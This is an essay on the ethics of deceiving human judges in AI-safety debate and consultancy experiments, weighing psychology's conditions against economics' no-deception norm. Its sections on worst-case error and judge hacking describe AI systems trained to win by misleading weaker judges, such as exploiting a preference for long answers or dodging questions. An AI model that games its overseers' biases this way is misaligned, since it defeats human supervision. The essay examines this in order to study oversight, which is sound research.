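# The ethics of deceiving participants in adversarial tests of human judges

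## What judges are put through in these experiments

In an adversarial judge experiment, researchers show people arguments built to mislead them and measure how often the arguments succeed. Each participant acts as a judge, reading the arguments and deciding which of two answers to a question is right. The experiments come out of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. Some of the field's proposals for supervising advanced systems leave the final decision to a person, and the supervision fails if that person is easy to fool. To find out how easily people are fooled, researchers have to try to fool them, and the disciplines that experiment on people disagree about when researchers may do that.

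### Debate and its judge

The best known of these proposals is debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) worried that an advanced system may give answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to find, so they proposed having a second, equally capable system look for them. Two AI systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and in training each system learns to maximise its own chance of winning, so the judge's verdicts determine what the systems learn.

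A debate might concern a short story in which a gardener steals a silver watch from a study during a dinner party. Both debaters have read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the lines they quote. One debater accuses the gardener and points to soil on the study carpet. The other accuses the host's niece, who is innocent but owes money and left the table for ten minutes. This debater adds that the soil proves nothing, because the niece had walked in the garden that afternoon. The first debater then quotes a line in which she changes her shoes before dinner. If debate works as intended, exchanges like this narrow the dispute to something the judge can check, and the gardener's accuser wins.

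Irving and colleagues rest the scheme on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. A judge H who can check a statement in feasible (polynomial) time can, working alone on a question q, settle only problems in the class P. If a debater may supply a supporting statement x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) holds", which make up the larger class NP. If an opponent may answer with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x holds up against every possible y. Each further turn adds another quantifier, and with polynomially many turns, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play at any board game of polynomial length.

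The judge in this theorem, H, has limited powers but, unlike a person, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues treat whether a human can take H's place as a question for experiment. If people turn out to be too weak to judge some class of questions, they write, an honest admission of ignorance would be fine, but "successful lies could be disastrous".

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) called for testing debate on people. They suggested that debate improves a judge's reasoning if the judge's ability is above some threshold, but that below it the debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases and make the judge's reasoning worse. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on. Because the AI systems of 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters in their place, on questions where the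 experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not.

The original proposal doesn't require either debater to lie. Both may choose the same answer, and the hope is that training will end with two honest systems. But to test whether honesty wins, researchers need someone to argue dishonestly, so in both papers the experimenter assigns one debater the false answer. The debater who made the case against the niece was therefore following a researcher's instructions.

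Neither paper discusses whether researchers may deceive the judges. Irving and Askell come near the subject twice. They say that their human stand-ins for AI "will not be secret", unlike studies in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine, and their sample instructions tell judges that the main goal is to work out who is telling the truth. Later they consider adding a debate to a well-known study of racial discrimination in hiring, and note that the employers in that study did not know they were in an experiment, but they treat this only as a difference in design.

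### Consultancy

Many of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, a simpler arrangement in which a single adviser argues to the judge unopposed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the adviser the true or the false answer with equal probability, so a judge who trusted every adviser would be right half the time. In the theft case, the judge would hear only from the gardener's accuser or only from the niece's, and would have to work out whether that adviser had been given the true answer. Michael and colleagues doubled the amount of text and quotation the adviser could use per turn, to match the combined allowance of two debaters.

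Consultancy was meant as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Raters who cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one will reward plausible answers, including false ones. Judges were right 84% of the time in debate, compared with 74% in consultancy.

In consultancy, unlike in debate, nobody contradicts an adviser who argues for a false answer. This matters more when the subject is real, since a mistaken belief about a fictional character does the judge much less harm. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. Among judges who held mainstream beliefs, 22.9% of judgements went from right to wrong after consultancy, compared with 8.6% after debate.

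### Why success against ordinary arguments is weak evidence

Let e(a) stand for the share of judges who pick the wrong suspect after reading argument a. Average-case performance is the mean of e(a) over the arguments a researcher happens to test. Worst-case performance is the largest value of e(a) over every argument anyone could make. (In a debate, a is the liar's side of the exchange, met by the best replies the honest debater can find.)

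The average and worst-case error rates can be very different. Suppose there are a hundred ways to argue against the niece, of which 98 each mislead 5% of judges and two each mislead 90%. A study that drew arguments at random would find an error rate of 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 7%, and researchers might reasonably call the judges reliable. A debater trained to win would find the other two arguments and use only those, and the error rate would be 90%. A worst-case guarantee is a claim about the error rate under the most misleading argument. One successful attack, meaning an argument designed to make the judge choose the false answer, can refute such a guarantee, but no experiment can establish it because nobody can try every argument.

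In a small demonstration by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, its mistakes were scattered across the digits. When a liar chose half the pixels, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Debate still raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the remaining errors were where an opponent could find them.

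Human debaters may not lie well enough to test the judges properly. Irving and Askell warn that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might conclude that honesty wins, when more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. People may also lie badly because they have scruples about it, and an honest debater's win over a reluctant liar is weak evidence about a trained AI system. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* describes work at OpenAI in late 2019, in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues sought a format where judges would be right more than 90% of the time, even against the most devious strategies the researchers could devise. Their early free-form debates fell short of this goal. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered attention away from weak points, and even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on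 a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

The clearest recent evidence on optimised arguments comes from a study whose judge was itself an AI model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker, fixed model accepted its solution. As training went on, the rewards rose, but the share of correct solutions fell and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less closely. Because the judge was fixed, this decline came from changes in the arguments it received. Adding a critic, which was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge's performance stable for much longer. But when the critic could write at any length, it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques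 at 150 words or fewer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this kind of exploitation "judge hacking" in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It is uncertain how far it carries over to people. A person, unlike a fixed model, can notice a trick and grow wary of it. But in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the experiments that compared debate with consultancy, Bowman (2023) reported that after months of practice judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman asked whether people have blind spots that no amount of correction will remove.

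A researcher would have to show many misleading arguments to many people to search for human judges' blind spots as thoroughly as Kenton and colleagues searched for a model's. The researcher would learn the most about the worst case from the arguments that misled the most judges.

### Two ways to mislead a judge

Suppose the judge in the theft study names the niece. Someone has misled the judge, but it matters who, and about what.

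The niece's accuser has given a false argument about the question, meaning a misleading case for a wrong answer. Such an argument can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The niece does owe money, and she did leave the table. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar study in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective stories about a missing necklace, briefcase and trophy in which one side accused an innocent suspect. They forbade their AI debaters to invent facts, but devices such as needless jargon and sheer length, taken together, still shifted verdicts towards whichever side used them.

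An experimenter deceives a judge about the study by causing the judge to hold false beliefs about what the research is, who takes part or what will happen. This can occur even if none of the arguments is false, for instance if the experimenter says that two retired detectives wrote the speeches when a language model wrote both. Arguments can also mislead judges who have not been deceived about the study, just as jurors who hear a defence lawyer argue for a guilty client may reach the wrong verdict even though nobody has deceived them about what a trial is.

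One might object that the distinction lets the experimenter off lightly, since the experimenter commissioned the case against the niece and hopes to learn whether it works. The objection seems weak if the judge knows that bluffing is allowed, just as a poker player who loses to a bluff has no complaint against the person who organised the game. It is much stronger if the judge doesn't know, so a good deal depends on what the experimenter says beforehand.

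### Four levels of disclosure

Only the experimenter's role changes across the versions below. The debate is the same word for word, and in it the niece's accuser tries to mislead the judge about who took the watch.

| Disclosure level | What the experimenter tells the judge | Has the experimenter misled the judge about the study? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full disclosure | "We assigned one debater an innocent suspect. That debater will use whatever persuades. We are measuring how often such debaters win." | No. |
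| General warning | "Some of the arguments in this study may be misleading." | No, though the judge cannot tell whether this debate contains such an argument or what form it takes. |
| Silence | "Read the debate and decide who took the watch." | Disputed. The experimenter has said nothing false, but the judge may assume that both debaters mean what they say. |
| False assurance | "Both debaters have read the story and honestly believe what they argue." | Yes, about the debaters' sincerity and how they came by their sides. |

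Even with full disclosure, the experimenter doesn't tell the judge which debater has the innocent suspect, since that would end the test. But the judge knows that the experimenter is withholding this. Barnes and colleagues came close to full disclosure, telling judges that both players were trying to convince them and that exactly one was trying to make true claims. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the same people served as debaters and judges, so they knew from experience how the game worked.

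Judges who aren't told how advisers came by their answers can infer more in a debate than in a consultancy. When two debaters accuse different suspects of a theft that only one person committed, any judge can see that one debater must be wrong, though not that the error is deliberate. A judge who hears a single adviser has no disagreement to suggest that the answer might be wrong. Real studies can also fall between the levels. Liu and colleagues told judges to choose the side accusing the actual culprit, which revealed that the other side was accusing someone else, but they introduced judges to the rhetorical devices under study only after the verdict.

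In debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, the judge would know that two systems were competing to win, so full disclosure looks like the more realistic test for that use. The case for the false assurance is stronger where the experiment models someone who trusts the adviser, as a chatbot user might. A warned judge may be more suspicious than such a user, and may distrust the gardener's accuser as well.

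There are three competing positions on which of these studies a researcher may run. The position common in psychology permits even the false assurance, provided that the question matters, no honest method would answer it, the harm is small, a review board (the committee that approves research on people) agrees, and the judge learns the truth in a debriefing. The rule in experimental economics forbids the assurance because experimenters must not tell participants falsehoods, but it still allows the niece's accuser to argue. On the third view, judges can make the deception permissible by agreeing in advance to a study that will mislead them in ways they do not yet know.

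Some of this disagreement is about three questions of fact. The first is whether judges who finished a study believing something false, about the world or about the research, still believe part of it after the debriefing. The second is whether people who learn that a researcher lied to them distrust later studies, including those by researchers who never lied. The third is how much a warning changes the way judges read, and so whether an error rate measured on people who expected or had agreed to be misled also holds for people who had done neither.

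## The case for allowing deception with safeguards

To measure how often people believe a dishonest adviser they trust, a researcher needs participants who trust the adviser. If the experimenter in the theft study warns participants that the adviser may have the wrong suspect, they will trust the adviser less, and the study will begin to measure how well people detect a liar when they are looking for one. The researcher also can't just ask people how they would respond, because an argument that exploits a blind spot relies on a weakness the judge doesn't know about and so can't report.

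Even Kelman (1967), one of the best-known critics of deception, conceded that many significant problems "probably cannot be investigated without the use of deception", at least with the methods then available. He wrote this in *Human use of human subjects*, a founding text of the case against lying to participants. *Deception in Experiments*, a later review of the evidence, opens with the passage.

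Defenders add that the harm can be small and that researchers can repair it. A judge who believes the false assurance in the theft study loses perhaps twenty minutes and names the wrong fictional thief, and then the experimenter explains what was false. Not knowing how judges perform when they are off guard can also harm people. If a company relies on human supervisors because they did well in tests where every judge was on guard, anyone harmed by the supervisors' mistakes will not have agreed to that risk.

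Deception spread through psychology before the profession had agreed on conditions for its use. *Intentional Deception of Human Subjects in Research* reports that the share of studies using deception rose from 18% in 1948 to 37% at a later count. According to *The Psychologist*, when the psychologist Edgar Vinacke asked in the 1950s how to balance science against the treatment of participants, few colleagues were ready to discuss it.

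### The American Psychological Association's conditions

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010) sets the conditions that most American psychologists work under. Standard 8.07 covers deception and Standard 8.08 covers debriefing. Neither defines deception, so it is arguable whether silence counts. But Standard 8.02 requires psychologists to tell participants the purpose of the research and anything foreseeable that might affect their willingness to take part. A psychologist who hides that the theft study measures how often liars win therefore needs a justification, even if everything in the instructions is true.

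**Scientific value.** The psychologist must determine that the study's significant prospective scientific, educational or applied value justifies the deception. In the theft study, the false assurance may meet this condition if the judges represent chatbot users who trust what they are told, but it adds no value if they represent supervisors who would know that the debaters were competing.

The size of the study matters too. To tell an error rate of 30% from one of 40%, a researcher needs about 350 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A board could reasonably refuse to let a researcher lie to 40 people in a study too small to answer its question. Herrera objects that nobody can reliably assess a study's value in advance, because psychologists run experiments to see what happens and the value of the answer may not be clear for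 years. But boards face this difficulty whether they approve a study or refuse it.

**No feasible alternative.** The psychologist must also determine that no effective honest procedure is feasible. Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes a way to check this, called the quasi-control technique. The researcher runs a pilot with less deception than planned, then questions the participants exhaustively about what they thought was happening. If they did not detect the researcher's purpose, the milder version is the more ethical choice. In the pilot for the theft study, the experimenter would stay silent instead of giving the false assurance. If judges said afterwards that they had believed the debaters were sincere, the experimenter would not need the assurance, and a board could refuse it on that ground alone. This result is more likely in consultancy, where there is no second debater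 to raise doubts.

The experimenter could also use a partly honest substitute for the false assurance. Several hundred people would read the story without the line about the niece's shoes, and those who sincerely concluded that she took the watch would write the case against her. The experimenter could then truthfully tell judges that the writer believed it. But these writers would be mistaken, not trying to mislead, and their arguments would probably be weaker than a deceptive debater's. The substitute might be good enough for studying ordinary error, but not for studying the worst case.

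Staying silent about deception has to pass the same test, with a general warning as the alternative. *Deceiving subjects* describes how a University of Utah review board considered requiring consent forms to mention deception and decided against it. Leslie Francis, a philosopher on the board, suggested telling students that some studies deceive before they joined the subject pool, from which many researchers recruit. Francis thought this would not bias any particular study. A board that agreed could ask the theft researchers to give such a warning before it allowed them to stay silent about the deception in their own study.

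Psychologists may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. A story about a stolen watch meets this rule at either disclosure level. The same design might break it with a different question, for instance if a persuasive consultant told cancer patients that their treatment was useless. The rule does not rule out deception that causes milder feelings, such as embarrassment at having fallen for a bad argument.

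**Early explanation.** Psychologists must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. Researchers value this latitude because a judge who learns that the debaters were acting may tell a friend who has yet to take part. But in a study that recruits for four months, the first judge could believe the false assurance for that long. The delay does little damage when the debates are about a fictional watch, but judges might act on what they read in debates about medicine, and a board could reasonably insist on an explanation before they went home.

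One safeguard lets participants withdraw their data once they learn about the deception. This protects them, but it can distort an adversarial judge experiment, because the judges whom the argument fooled have the most reason to be annoyed. Suppose 30 of 100 judges wrongly name the niece, and ten of those 30 withdraw. The measured error rate falls from 30% to 20 out of 90, or about 22%, and the attack looks weaker than it was. The researcher can report how many judges withdrew, but not how they had answered.

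Standard 8.08 also requires psychologists to take reasonable steps to correct any participant misconceptions they are aware of. A researcher running a judge experiment has a record of every wrong verdict, and so knows which judges left with which false answer, whereas in many experiments the psychologist can only guess what participants wrongly believe. The duty applies to silence as well as to the false assurance, since a judge can be wrong about the watch in either version. Psychologists may delay or withhold the debriefing for scientific or humane reasons if they take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. Whether a correction removes the false belief is a separate empirical question.

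The code binds the Association's members and student affiliates, and licensing boards and other bodies may adopt it. It covers only what psychologists do as psychologists, so it does not apply to a computer scientist who runs the theft study at an AI company.

### A revision still in draft

These standards date from 2002. Later amendments concerned other matters, such as torture (Carll, *Revision of APA Ethics Code*). In December 2024 the American Psychological Association proposed a complete revision, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024). Sixty-six groups were among those who commented before the comment period closed in March 2025, and the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) told its members to expect a new draft and another round of comment. The Association had not adopted the revision by August 2026, when its programme of convention sessions, *Ethics Committee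 Presents*, still included one on the "current draft".

The 2024 draft merges the tests of value and necessity. Psychologists could deceive people if honest methods could not achieve the value of the research, and would no longer have to show separately that this value was significant enough to justify deception. Taken literally, this rule would allow a trivial study that required deception. The draft's general principles still call for weighing benefits against risks, but the Association can't enforce those principles.

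A change to debriefing matters more for judge experiments. Psychologists must currently correct any misconception they know of, but under the draft they would correct only the misconceptions that participants express about the research, such as a judge's belief that the debaters were sincere. A judge might also leave a debate on vaccines with a false belief about their safety and never mention it. The current standard covers that belief if the researcher knows of it, but the draft arguably does not, because the belief isn't about the research.

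### The Belmont principles and the federal rules

American law on human-subjects research takes its principles from the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979. The commission named three: respect for persons, beneficence (securing people's well-being and not harming them) and justice (sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly). The Online Ethics Center's *Commentary On "Do the Ends Justify the Means?"* identifies respect for persons as the principle that bears on deception, because it requires that people enter research voluntarily and with adequate information.

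The commission did allow researchers to withhold some information if the omission was truly necessary, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. It also wanted researchers always to answer direct questions about the research truthfully. Silence in the theft study can meet these conditions, but if a judge asks whether both debaters mean what they say, the experimenter must not answer yes. The false assurance is much harder to reconcile with the conditions, because it gives the judge that untruthful answer without being asked.

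Review boards apply the binding rules, which are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). A board has at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. It must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge to be gained. It should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge as risks of the research. A board could therefore give weight to what a study shows about which arguments fool people, but should disregard the chance that somebody will later use those arguments to deceive.

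Before a study begins, participants normally receive an explanation of its purposes and procedures. A board may approve a consent process that omits or alters this information if it finds and documents that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no greater likelihood or degree of harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
- the researchers could not practicably do the research without the alteration;
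- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do without the identifying details;
- the alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

The theft study easily passes the test of minimal risk, because people meet slanted arguments every day in advertising and politics. The second condition raises the same questions as the Association's clause on feasible alternatives. A board could more readily refuse permission under a provision that limits how it may alter the consent process. The board may waive consent altogether if the study meets the conditions above, but if it only alters the consent process, people must still receive the information that a reasonable person would want in order to decide whether to take part. Few people would need to know in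 advance that one debater in a detective story is defending the wrong answer. More might want to know that the experimenter was going to lie to them, and a board that thought so could let the experimenter withhold information but forbid the false assurance, without having to find that anyone would be harmed.

One exemption from full review covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance and respond in speech, in writing or on a recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting ill effect, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. There are also conditions on how researchers record and protect the answers. Reading a debate about a watch could qualify. The exemption doesn't apply if researchers deceive participants about the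 nature or purposes of the research, unless the participants have agreed beforehand to be misled. The false assurance probably counts as such deception, and a board could reasonably decide that silence does too if most judges would assume the debaters were sincere. A study that loses the exemption may still not need a hearing before the whole board, because the chair or an experienced member can approve listed kinds of minimal-risk research alone, though refusing a study takes the full procedure.

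A company's own studies often fall outside these requirements. The federal rules apply to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. An AI company that pays for the theft study itself, and whose work no agency regulates in this way, may run it without a review board, although state law may still apply and the company can choose to hire a board. A university running the same study on a federal grant would need approval or an exemption. Under the Association's 2024 draft, psychologists working independently of an institution or funder would have to follow standards comparable to those for board-approved research, but the draft would bind only the psychologists on a company's staff.

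Canada's three federal research agencies require the universities and hospitals they fund to follow the Tri-Council Policy Statement in all research on people under their auspices, whoever pays for the study. Like the American rules, the policy does not cover a company with no such ties. The conditions for altering consent are also similar, including that the research must pose minimal risk and be impracticable to do otherwise. But Canadian researchers must afterwards debrief participants and let them withdraw their data wherever this is possible, practicable and appropriate. The American regulations on altered consent do not include a right to withdraw data, so a deceived judge in the United States would usually get it from the psychologists' code or from a review board that required it.

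### Whether harmless deception still wrongs people

Suppose one of the judges was once married to a practised liar and has since refused to take part in anything that exploits trust. The experimenter assures this judge that both debaters are sincere, and the judge correctly names the gardener. The experimenter has still led the judge into something the judge had decided never to do, even though nobody is distressed and no false belief about the watch needs correcting.

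Critics of deception have cases like this in mind when they say that it can wrong people without harming them. In *Ethical Issues in Different Social Science Methods*, Kelman (1982) lists misrepresenting a study's purpose and exposing people to stress as separate concerns, so a study that causes no stress can still be objectionable because it misrepresents its purpose. Kelman had earlier objected, in a 1967 article, that experimenters lied to participants in ways they would not have thought of lying to other people, and saw no reason why someone entering a laboratory should lose the respect that people owe one another. In *Justifying Deception*, Clarke raises the problem that someone deceived about an important aspect of a study doesn't fully understand it, and so doesn't seem able to give informed consent to it.

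The developmental psychologist Diana Baumrind made the most sustained attack on deception in research. In 1964 she criticised Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person painful electric shocks, for distressing participants and abusing their trust. By 1985 she objected to intentional deception in research as such. She argued that it violates people's right to decide for themselves what to take part in, and researchers' duties to protect participants and to be trustworthy. Part of this argument is about consequences, since Baumrind thought that lying researchers damage their profession and the public's trust in it, but the right to decide does not depend on such damage.

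One reply is that a lie takes away people's choice only if they would have chosen differently knowing the truth. Most people who agree to spend twenty minutes on a detective story would presumably also agree if they knew that one debater was bluffing. The Association's 1992 code came close to adopting this view. It forbade psychologists to deceive people about significant aspects of a study that would affect their willingness to participate. The 2002 revision replaced that clause with the narrower one about pain and severe distress, so the present standard gives less protection to a judge who would have refused on principle.

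Researchers can test the reply with what Athabasca University calls the assumed consent technique. They describe the study fully and accurately to people who will not take part in it and ask whether they would have agreed to participate. If half refuse, a board has good reason to stop the study. If 95 of 100 agree, the board knows that most people would accept the deception, but some of the real judges would also refuse, as the other five did, and the experimenter can't tell which ones.

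Defenders also point to what deceived participants say afterwards. Milgram sent his participants a questionnaire, and about 84% of those who replied said they were glad or very glad to have taken part, while just over 1% were sorry. In a 1983 survey of 464 students who had taken part in psychology experiments, Stephen Smith and Deborah Richardson found that those who had been in deception studies reported more enjoyment and more educational benefit than those who had not. These results are decent evidence that participants don't generally feel injured when they learn the truth.

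It is weaker evidence that the deception was permissible. Smith and Richardson did not assign students to be deceived, and deception experiments may be more interesting than filling in questionnaires. Some people may also be reluctant to admit, to the researchers or to themselves, that they were fooled. Many of Milgram's participants showed severe distress during the experiment, so Standard 8.07 would forbid it today, yet most said they were glad to have taken part. If participants can approve afterwards of a study that the profession's own rules forbid, their approval can't be what makes a study acceptable.

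Baumrind's objection can therefore hold even if surveys of participants are very favourable, and the federal rules allow boards to consider it. Before approving altered consent, a board must find that the alteration will not adversely affect participants' rights or their welfare. Data on how judges felt afterwards bear on their welfare, so a board member who believes that people have a right not to be lied to about what they are joining could accept all of those data and still vote against the false assurance.

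## The case that experimenters should never lie

A board member could also vote against the false assurance without thinking that it wrongs the judge at all. The next researcher who recruits that judge will need the judge to believe the instructions, and the judge may not. Experimental economists, who study how people bargain, trade and cooperate for real money, guard against this with their no-deception norm: experimenters do not lie to participants, however valuable the study and however thorough the debriefing. (Whether a debater's lies count as the experimenter's own is a separate dispute.)

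### How the norm arose

The norm against deception began partly as a reaction to psychology. Sidney Siegel, a psychologist and statistician whose work inspired the early experimental economists, warned in 1964 that college students had grown used to experimental hoaxes and might not believe an experimenter who promised to pay them. Vernon Smith, who later shared a Nobel prize for founding the field, argued in 1976 that economists should never deceive participants. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, cites the economist David Cooper, who emailed Charles Plott and other early experimenters to ask how the norm had taken hold. They recalled no founding decision. The norm grew out of Smith's and Plott's early papers, and one motive was to convince economic theorists that economists' experiments were cleaner than psychologists'.

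When *Experimental Economics*, the field's main journal, first appeared in 1998, its editors asked only that authors carefully explain any deception. The journal now refuses to consider papers that use it. Individual economists are less strict, according to a survey by Michał Krawczyk cited in *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (Hersch, 2015). Among economists who had reviewed a paper they considered deceptive, 33% said they would always recommend rejecting such a paper, 52% would treat the deception as a major weakness, and 15% said it would make little difference.

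### Morality, control and the shared pool

Smith opposed deception on moral grounds, writing in 2017, "My real reason was that it is immoral." Gneezy separates a narrow version of this view, on which experimenters must honour the payments they promise, from a broad one, on which lying is wrong whatever happens to the money. Suppose the experimenter in the theft study promises £5 to every judge who names the thief, then tells all the judges that they were right and pays them all, including those who wrongly named the niece. This satisfies the narrow version, because everyone who earned £5 received it, but on the broad version the experimenter has still wronged the judges who named the niece by lying to them.

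Economists don't apply the broad version consistently. Economics journals publish audit studies, in which researchers send assistants to pretend to shop for a car or apply for a job and then compare how sellers or employers treat them. Each lie takes time that a salesperson could have spent with a real customer. Gneezy doubts that ethics sustains the norm today. The exception makes more sense if the aim is to protect a pool of participants, because the car dealers won't take part in later laboratory experiments.

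The practical case starts from the fact that economists infer what people want from what they choose, which works only if the economists know what those people believe. In the dictator game, one participant receives $10 and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Someone who keeps all of it may be selfish, or may doubt that the stranger exists. Norman Frohlich and colleagues found in 2001 that a version with very strict anonymity seemed to make participants doubt this, and that the doubt affected how they played.

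Judge experiments are open to the same problem. Suppose judges who believe the assurance that both debaters are sincere wrongly name the niece 60% of the time, and judges who doubt it do so 30% of the time. The error rate will be 60% if every judge believes the assurance and 45% if only half do. An experimenter who sees 45% can't tell whether the argument is weaker than expected or some judges doubted the assurance. The false assurance therefore becomes less useful as more people expect it, and each researcher who uses it may lead more people to expect it.

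This last point is the one most economists find convincing. Hersch calls it the "argument from public bads" and sets it out roughly as follows. Participants' beliefs about an experiment come partly from the instructions and partly from what they already think of experimenters. If they know that earlier researchers lied, they may reasonably discount what an honest researcher tells them. The honest researcher doesn't know by how much, and so can't interpret their choices. The researcher who lied gets the publication, and other people bear much of the harm. Tim Cason, a former editor of *Experimental Economics*, used to say, half in jest, that the journal might publish a paper that used deception but would then reject every later paper from the same laboratory.

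### Lying and leaving things out

No experimenter can tell participants everything, so the norm needs a line between permissible silence and deception. The economist John Hey allowed experimenters to withhold information but not to give false information. In 2008 Ralph Hertwig and Andreas Ortmann wrote that researchers across disciplines had come to agree on a similar line, under which keeping quiet about the hypothesis or the range of experimental conditions does not count as deception. In 2019 Ortmann proposed a stricter version, under which experimenters would never say anything false and would leave out only a minimal set of facts.

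The line is harder to apply to statements that are true but misleading. Gneezy gives the example of a 58-year-old man who says he is closer to 50 than to 40. He hasn't lied, but a stranger may well picture someone in his late forties. The experimenter in the theft study could do much the same by saying, "We chose both debaters for their close reading of the story." If that is true, it isn't a lie, but many judges would conclude from it that both debaters mean what they say.

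Experimenters can also mislead participants by staying silent. Krawczyk counts a message as deceptive by omission if the experimenter intentionally leaves out relevant information without participants realising, and knowing it would probably change what some of them do or make them much less willing to take part. Staying silent in the theft study seems to fit this definition, because judges who knew that one debater had been given an innocent suspect would probably read that debater's speech differently.

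Hersch argues that economists can't justify banning lies while allowing other ways of misleading participants on the grounds that a ban protects the pool of participants they share. If participants who learn about a lie will discount later instructions, so may participants who learn that an experimenter misled them without lying. Economics journals nonetheless publish studies that mislead without lying. In one trust experiment, Mary Rigdon and colleagues matched players by how cooperative they had been and didn't tell them, because knowing might have changed how they played.

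The objection is good, though it may go a little too far. A participant who discovers a lie learns that an experimenter's statements can be false. Someone who discovers an omission can still believe the next experimenter's explicit promises, having learned only that the instructions were incomplete, which most people could have guessed. So the shared-pool argument gives economists some reason to treat lies as worse than omissions, but not to treat misleading omissions as harmless.

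### What economists and students think

Gary Charness, Anya Samek and Jeroen van de Ven tested how far economists agree about the line. They wrote to 1,554 experimental economists in 2018, and 788 responded. In 2020 they put similar questions to 445 students on the participant lists of three economics laboratories, in Santa Barbara, Arizona and Nottingham. Both groups read seven descriptions of experimental practices and rated how deceptive each was, and how appropriate it would be if there were no other good way to answer the research question (the students' version added that the issue was important). The table gives the average ratings, on scales from 1 ("not at all") to 7.

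| Practice | Deceptive: researchers | Deceptive: students | Appropriate if no alternative: researchers | Appropriate if no alternative: students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using actors or computers that follow a script, without telling participants | 5.33 | 4.20 | 3.88 | 5.29 |
| Relying on participants to misread the instructions, for example by calling a 75% chance "random" | 4.78 | 4.30 | 3.70 | 4.88 |
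| Announcing ten rounds, then adding ten more | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.75 | 4.82 |
| Reporting what "a sample" of others chose, without saying that it is unrepresentative | 3.76 | 3.86 | 4.76 | 5.08 |
| Running a field experiment on people who don't know they are in one | 3.23 | 4.53 | 5.25 | 4.67 |
| Promising random partners each round, but drawing them only from a subgroup | 3.20 | 2.88 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
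| Using people's answers in ways they don't know about | 3.18 | 3.72 | 5.19 | 4.99 |

The researchers' ratings don't closely follow Hey's distinction. They rated undisclosed actors and computers as the most deceptive practice, though the description mentions only that the experimenter withholds information. They rated the subgroups as much less deceptive, even though the experimenter tells those participants something that isn't quite true. Perhaps they care more about how much the hidden fact would matter to the participant than about whether a statement is false.

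This is awkward for anyone who wants to run the theft study by withholding information rather than lying. The researcher chose the niece as the suspect for her accuser to name, so the accuser resembles an actor following a script. A reviewer from economics might well call the study deceptive even if the instructions were entirely true.

When there was no alternative, researchers excused the milder practices more readily than the serious ones. For most of the seven practices, more than 40% of researchers gave one of the top two ratings for appropriateness, but only about 20% did so for undisclosed actors or for wording designed to be misread. None of the descriptions involved a lie as direct as the false assurance, so we can't tell from the survey whether economists would accept such a lie if the research question were important enough.

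Students were more tolerant of deception, rating how unethical it is in general at 2.75 on average, compared with 4.68 among the researchers. Three quarters said they would take part in experiments at least as often if they knew that the laboratory had deceived them. However, people who resent deception may already have left the participant lists or ignored the survey. Economists give up some studies to earn their participants' trust, but only 27% of the students knew that their laboratory had a no-deception policy.

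### Whether one lie spoils the next experiment

Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To deceive or not to deceive*, deceived participants to measure how much deception damages a participant pool. They worked at a laboratory in Berkeley that keeps two lists of participants, one of them under the no-deception rule. The laboratory occasionally lets researchers deceive people on the no-deception list, then moves those people to the other list.

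In the first round, 261 people played a trust game. One player received $20 and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner chose how much to send back. In half the sessions, 132 people played with one another. In the other half, 129 people believed they had human partners but were playing against a computer program that imitated earlier players. They learned the truth while waiting for their money. Two to three weeks later, everyone received an invitation to what looked like an unrelated study by a different researcher.

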